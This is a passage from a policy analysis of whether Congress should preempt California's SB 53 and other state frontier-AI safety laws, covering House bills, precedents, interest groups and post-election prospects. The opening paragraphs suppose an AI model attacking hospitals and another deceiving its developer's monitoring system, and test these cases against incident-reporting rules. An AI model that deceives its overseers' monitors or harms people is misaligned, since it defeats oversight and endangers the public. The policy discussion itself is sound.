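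SB 53 and both House proposals would require the company to alert an authority within 24 hours if the model were still attacking hospitals when the engineers found out. Under the House proposals, that authority must be a law enforcement agency. The opt-in covers only reports that companies submit to Commerce, so California's attorney general might not receive the 24-hour alert.

Both House proposals would end California's reporting duty before Commerce had to open its own reporting channel. If the incident came two months after enactment and posed no imminent danger, the company might have nobody to report it to.

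If the model had instead deceived the company's monitoring system without hurting anyone, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both cover the deception, provided it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act has no equivalent category, though the deception might count as a failure of the model's safeguards.

### The case for a single federal rule

According to American Action Forum, supporters of preemption argue that consistent national standards help innovation and reduce fragmentation. For frontier models, state laws currently differ only slightly. Illinois and New York both set a 72-hour reporting deadline and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Both also require large developers to file ownership information, and Illinois requires outside audits. A company can meet all of these rules by following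 the strictest one on each point, which takes some legal work but does not require a different model for each state.

Fu and Phillips-Robins compared several earlier technologies for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53. They found that differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption unless the industry also serves a national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. They think AI model development serves such a market because training costs a lot up front, serving another customer costs relatively little, and developers can build many products on the same model. They called this the strongest case for federal regulation of AI, but at the time they considered the threat of conflicting state laws "plausible, but unrealized".

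Nutrition labeling is a useful precedent for the House bills. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labeling rules, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, and the George H. W. Bush administration was skeptical at first. Congress then wrote strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration came around. This gave manufacturers uniform labels while still letting states act against violations.

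Both House proposals offer states a similar deal. The comparison with nutrition labeling supports preemption in principle, but preemption was acceptable in that case because the federal rules were strict. A label is also easier to standardize than a safety test. Nutrition science changes more slowly than AI, so a fixed federal rule on labeling is less likely to become useless within a few years.

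A second argument is that judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information and specialists whom few states could recruit. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that the federal government is better placed to assess such risks, and compare the task to regulating nuclear plants and medicines. They add that federal capacity still lagged far behind that of Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI's loss of its director in July 2026 was a setback.

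Federal expertise is a good reason for the federal government to test models, but a weaker reason to stop California from collecting documents. Cal OES can receive incident reports without a weapons laboratory, though it needs staff who can understand them. Its quick conclusion that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable suggests that the state could use help, which federal officials could provide without displacing the state's law.

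Companies should also be careful about asking for a single expert regulator. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation too much. If the FRONTIER Act's verifiers or emergency orders caused delays, developers could not avoid them by moving to another state.

The third argument is that one state's rule can affect people who had no vote on it. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so a California limit on training would affect users in Texas. SB 53 mostly gives people in other states a benefit that California pays for, since California funds enforcement and people everywhere can read the frameworks that companies publish because of the law.

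One state law that Congress has overridden is Vermont's 2014 requirement to label genetically modified food. No other state had a binding requirement, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states were considering bills. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred state labeling rules and set a much weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that overriding an outlier state makes sense when its rule is flawed in substance and likely to become the national standard. They considered Vermont's rule flawed because experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk.

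SB 53 does not fit that pattern well. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the House bills copy much of its structure, and its critics more often call it too weak than too strict. California's proposed limits on computing for AI research would fit better. If no other state adopted them, California alone would restrict research by companies that serve the whole country. Whether Congress should override the limits would still depend on how dangerous the research was, and experts disagree about that far more than they did about modified corn.

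The Vermont case is also a warning for states, because Congress quickly replaced the state's law with one that did much less.

### The case for keeping state law

States can try different rules before Congress picks one, and they have already done so for frontier AI. California wrote the basic duties, Illinois added mandatory audits, and sponsors in Congress borrowed from the state laws. Trying to apply California's law to the Hugging Face hack also showed that requiring an injury can exclude a serious loss of control.

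But frontier AI is not ideal for state experiments. Researchers can compare students in states with different school policies, but the few frontier AI developers operate everywhere, and most would probably adopt one set of practices for the whole country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Catastrophes are also rare, so a state could have an ineffective law for years without finding out. States can still learn which documents companies produce, what incidents they report and where the law's definitions fail, which is useful even if it does not show how many disasters the law prevented.

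Keeping state law also lets California act when federal officials are busy, understaffed or friendly with a company. The House proposals would let any state attorney general enforce the federal rules, so states could act on violations that federal officials ignore, and developers might face more potential enforcers than they do now. However, a federal lawsuit would block or pause a state's suit over the same violations, and states could not enforce a requirement that federal officials had weakened.

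This matters most if the federal agency is weak or serves the companies it is supposed to regulate. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a public review every two years, but only of whether to raise its coverage thresholds. If the agency raised them too far, California would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

Companies can influence state governments too, as the lobbying over SB 53 showed, and many developers are major employers and taxpayers in California. The better argument for having several regulators is that a company would find it harder to capture those in Washington, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield at the same time. Having several is also more expensive, and one of them might impose a bad rule. For transparency and incident reports, the benefit seems to outweigh these drawbacks, at least until a federal agency has shown that it can handle them. The case for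 a single federal decision is stronger for rules on how to train a model.

### Designs between full preemption and none

A federal floor would guarantee minimum protections everywhere while letting California go further. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act explicitly allows states to provide more protection than the bill does, although it preempts certain state rules. A floor would also protect people if California weakened SB 53. But the strictest state could still set the standard for companies in practice. California's 1967 waiver for car emissions was a similar compromise, and carmakers adapted to two standards. AI developers might find this harder if one government allowed them to train a model and the other did not.

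Congress could instead limit preemption to the models and companies that its own rules cover. States would then keep their authority over a bank's credit-scoring model or a powerful model below the federal compute threshold. This would avoid the worst outcome of the June draft, losing a state rule with nothing to replace it. But a company near the threshold might not know which government's rules would apply until training had finished. It could ask the federal agency to decide in advance, or follow the stricter rules.

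An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the arrangement. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has rarely settled the division between state and federal power in one attempt, and they recommend incremental steps for AI. That supports the Great American AI Act's three-year limit over the FRONTIER Act's permanent ban. But three years may be too short to build an agency and a market for auditors. Congress could address this by starting the three-year period when the federal duties take effect.

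State attorneys general can enforce the law best when they have the evidence and the right to proceed. The House proposals give them access to reports but let a federal suit take over the case. Congress could allow a state to continue if the federal government failed to pursue its suit within a fixed period. It could also require that the 24-hour incident reports go to affected states, which neither proposal clearly does.

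SB 53 already contains the least disruptive design, which is to let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of California's. If Congress removed the preemption clause, the FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably qualify because they require faster reporting than California's and cover the same main kinds of incident. The Great American AI Act's rules are less certain to qualify because they do not mention deceptive models. California's lawmakers could extend the same approach to frameworks and transparency reports.

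Companies would then prepare one set of documents, and the state duties would return if the federal ones became too weak. For industry, the problem is that California would decide what counts as equivalent. Congress could require the state to explain a refusal and let developers challenge it in court. That would give companies less certainty than preemption, but much more than current law.

### What companies, states and safety groups want

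Technology firms praised the Great American AI Act when it came out, according to the Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. However, the Washington Examiner reported that industry groups were among the draft's opponents.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it urged Congress to pass national safety rules before adjourning. These requests are consistent if OpenAI sees state law as a stopgap or wants the two governments to recognize each other's rules. It had suggested something like the second in a 2025 letter to Newsom, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or international safety arrangements. Its support for a stricter SB 53 therefore does not show that it would oppose preemption.

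Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal approach to frontier safety. In the 2026 Senate talks, it reportedly asked for public disclosure of risks and resisted an ongoing federal power to block models. The request for disclosure suggests that Anthropic would not want Congress to replace California's transparency rules with only a general duty of care. It is unclear whether the company would accept preemption in exchange for equally strong federal disclosures.

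State attorneys general stated their position most clearly in November 2025, when Bonta and colleagues from both parties told Congress that states need to use their existing laws and develop new approaches to AI. The House proposals would mostly let states keep using their existing laws and would give attorneys general a role in enforcing federal law, but they would not let states develop new approaches. For example, an attorney general could sue a developer for missing a federal deadline, but the state could not shorten that deadline if it proved too long.

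Safety and consumer groups disagree about how much state authority to give up. Insurance Journal reported that Public Citizen criticized the June draft. In September, Public Citizen joined Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports in asking for federal minimums that states could exceed. Other safety advocates were willing to support the FRONTIER Act despite its preemption clause because of its outside evaluations and emergency powers. There is more agreement about timing, since both critics and supporters of the act want state rules to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

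## Prospects in Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The result makes it much less likely that Congress will override SB 53 while offering little in return, as Republican leaders tried to do in 2025. Democrats will still lack the votes to enact a federal AI law alone, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

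Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a 19 November letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). With 56, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Republicans would also need 60 votes to pass any preemption bill outside budget reconciliation, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out after the 2025 moratorium failed. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republican senators.

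The veto matters because Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report from three days after the election. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before the report, which Reuters attributed partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubts that the industry's huge investments would pay off. The fall is therefore weak evidence that investors expect a law.

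### Who will run the committees

Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Maria Cantwell is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz. She opposed both 2025 attempts to preempt state AI laws but is open to a federal standard. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents her October principles as a guide for both executive action and legislation. She has not said publicly which state laws, if any, she would give up for a strong federal one.

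Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking to chair the House Science Committee. She told Reuters that Democrats would develop "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Lofgren opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, so she is unlikely to defend every California rule just because it comes from her state.

The House also referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If Democrats follow seniority, Frank Pallone of New Jersey will chair the committee. He and every other House Democrat who voted opposed the budget bill that contained the 2025 moratorium. That bill also cut taxes and Medicaid, so his vote is weak evidence of what he would accept on preemption alone.

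Chairs can also issue subpoenas. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. From January, Democrats could compel the companies to answer. Congress might then get, without passing a law, some of the information that companies give California under SB 53, and perhaps some that falls below the state's reporting threshold. But a committee has to know what to ask for, and its requests do not create a permanent duty to report.

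State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will also be in Congress. He won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is vacating, and his opponent, Connie Chan, conceded (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Wiener will have only one of 435 House votes, but he knows better than almost any other member how a preemption clause would affect SB 53.

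### The lame-duck session

The outgoing Congress can still pass laws until early January. Loren Duggan of Bloomberg Government said members had "a little bit more than a month" in Federal News Network's *The current Congress still has several weeks left to govern* (9 November 2026).

Republicans who want preemption have good reason to seek a deal before January, when they will lose control of the committees. Democrats have equally good reason to wait, because they already have enough votes to filibuster a bill they dislike and can negotiate as the majority after that. An earlier deal would require Republicans to offer more than they did in September, when the Senate talks stalled.

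The annual defense bill is the obvious vehicle for preempting state AI laws. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes legislation that has little to do with defense, such as a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act, but none of its nine divisions is devoted to AI. A short preemption clause could still fit into the division titled "Other Matters" or into a section elsewhere. However, the 2025 attempt leaked within days and caused a public fight, and there is no sign of a similar fight this year. The bill also matters to the AI industry because of export controls. On 23 November, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, issued a statement on Nvidia and the Commerce Department that also concerned export control legislation in the bill.

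Lawmakers could also attach AI rules to a year-end spending package, but none of the main negotiators appears to have proposed this. Since the election, neither Cruz nor Amy Klobuchar seems to have announced a plan to revive their stalled bill. Jay Obernolte does not appear to have announced a next step for the FRONTIER Act. When he introduced it in July, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance.

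Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner, has been more specific about her plans for 2027. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, told Reuters that she will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards and will seek to clarify that companies can be held responsible when AI systems act in harmful ways. The FRONTIER Act already provides for such evaluations, at least for the largest developers, but it does not address liability. Trahan's office does not appear to have said whether her next bill would keep the FRONTIER Act's ban on some state rules.

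Any bill that has not passed both chambers dies when this Congress ends, including the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in January, but the bill gets a new number and goes back to committee. The 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer would lose that progress. The Great American AI Act and the Cruz–Klobuchar proposal are still drafts, so they have no formal status to lose.

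### Divisions in both parties

Democrats broadly agree that Congress should regulate AI, but they disagree about how far to go. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to put guardrails in place quickly. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to provide a "day-one plan" that includes outside evaluation of models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement.

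The letter was addressed to Chuck Schumer, the current Democratic leader, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging him. Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a joint House–Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Two days after the election, Schumer said that protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize him for holding much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023, when he was majority leader. Private talks may be the easiest way to trade state authority for federal rules, but they would give the states and advocacy groups with the most to lose little chance to object.

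Others on the left want much stricter rules. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI companies.

Democrats have been less open about their disagreement over preemption. Three House Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would permanently block several kinds of state rules, even though the House Democrats' AI commission had rejected the earlier draft. Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state law. Democrats can avoid the subject while announcing plans, but they will have to take a position once they seek Republican votes.

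Republicans have argued publicly about preemption since 2025. At the start of 2026, Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* called it the party's biggest internal divide on technology. Many Republican-led states have written their own rules for technology platforms, and their members of Congress are reluctant to override them. Whittaker was writing for Third Way, a center-left think tank, but opposition from Republican governors to the 2025 moratorium supports this assessment.

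This split could help Democrats find the votes they need. Josh Hawley, for instance, already supports mandatory testing in a bill that has no preemption clause. Cruz would be much harder to win over without such a clause, because he considers displacing the patchwork of state laws one of the main reasons to legislate. Trump's position is less settled than his 2025 executive order suggests. On 6 November he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but he gave no details.

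### What AI money bought

Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Those funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about regulation:

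- Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was in the June primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent in the primaries.

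Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have kept a co-author of the RAISE Act out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not get an opponent of regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost.

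White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Of the 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, the side these industries backed lost nine. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

These defeats weaken the threat that members of Congress who defend state AI laws will lose their seats over it. They do not prove that voters rejected preemption, because Republicans were losing close races all over the country and AI money may have made little difference either way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which could matter in the next round of primaries.

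### What the polls asked

In exit polls, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. The answer is hard to interpret because the question combined the two subjects. A voter worried about electricity bills would count the same as one worried about AI-assisted bioweapons. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day.

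A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). In an October Reuters poll, most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations and thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

None of these questions, as reported, mentioned preemption. Someone who wants guardrails could want them from Congress, from California or from both. To ask a useful question, pollsters would have to explain what happens to state law and what replaces it. People might well favor "one national standard" but oppose "stopping states from enforcing their AI laws", though the FRONTIER Act would do both for some kinds of rules. Until pollsters ask about that tradeoff, members of Congress can cite these polls to show that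 the public wants regulation, but not that it accepts preemption.

### If Congress passes nothing

Blocking federal preemption of state AI laws requires fewer votes than any other outcome. Forty-one senators can sustain a filibuster, and if everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can uphold a veto. SB 53 would then stay in force, and no new federal statute would prevent California from tightening it in 2027.

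Most forecasts also favor this outcome, though some of them are old. In late 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought a deal on preemption would most likely fail because Congress was polarized and any bargain had to satisfy too many interest groups. The hacks of summer 2026 have since made inaction harder to defend, but after the election Reuters still gave any AI legislation "steep odds" while Trump is president. On 7 December, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith wrote that they expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, although they thought a federal standard was possible.

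Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, is more optimistic that a law will pass. He told Reuters that the probability is "much higher than people anticipate" and that a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. That is plausible, but his forecast then depends on a crisis whose timing nobody can predict. Without one, it still seems most likely that no federal statute will be enacted in 2027.

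### A federal standard that leaves stronger state laws

Many Democrats would prefer a federal floor. In December 2025, several senior House Democrats told Courier Newsroom that a national AI standard would be a first-year priority if they won the House. They did not want states to be the only line of defense forever. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted in April that Democrats might pursue a federal baseline while resisting attempts to override state rules. It also warned that industry opposition and divisions among Democrats could narrow the resulting legislation, even if the party won both chambers.

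A federal floor could pass the House with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate it would need at least four Republicans, who would have to accept new federal rules without getting uniform ones. Democrats could try to win their votes by limiting the bill to the largest developers, dropping new liability rules, or giving companies a quick appeal to the courts, which might satisfy Cruz's wish for "independent judges". They could also let developers use the same documents and tests to meet federal and state requirements.

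Trump would be the greater obstacle, because a federal floor would impose mandatory rules and leave in place the state laws he opposes. Mills suggests that Democrats could put AI rules into one of the bills Congress has to pass every year. Trump vetoed one of these, the defense bill, in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies, and Congress overrode him by large bipartisan majorities. But Republicans would be much less willing to override him for an AI rule than for the military's budget. The leaders of the defense committees, who did not want preemption in their bill in 2025, might also refuse a Democratic proposal. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so this route might not produce a law until late 2027.

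### A federal standard in exchange for limited preemption

Trump is most likely to sign a bill that makes this kind of trade, because it would give him some of the preemption he has asked Congress for. The FRONTIER Act is the most developed example. Democrats would get its audits and emergency powers, and Republicans would get its ban on some state rules, including most of SB 53.

In 2026, Trahan needed Republican partners to get a bill through a Republican House. In 2027, after the election, Democrats can pass their own version there and offer preemption only when they need Republican votes in the Senate, so they can demand more in return. The bill's critics, and some of its supporters, have already requested the two most likely additions. State rules would stay in force until the federal ones were working, and preemption would expire unless Congress renewed it.

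Liability may be harder to settle. Trahan and Van Hollen both want developers to be liable for harm their systems cause, while the White House has asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. A federal law could reconcile these positions by creating liability while limiting the states' role, but Trump has shown no interest in such a law. Leaving liability out would make a bill easier to pass, but it would give Democrats less to show for giving up state authority.

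There may be more agreement on testing and disclosure. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that safety requirements seem to have bipartisan support. She thought regulation might require independent testing and reports on companies' safety frameworks and incidents. SB 53 already requires the reports but not the testing, so a ban on state rules on the same subjects would displace the core of California's law. The 60th vote in the Senate may depend on that ban, but the bill would also need support from a Democratic majority in the House that includes Wiener and many other Californians.
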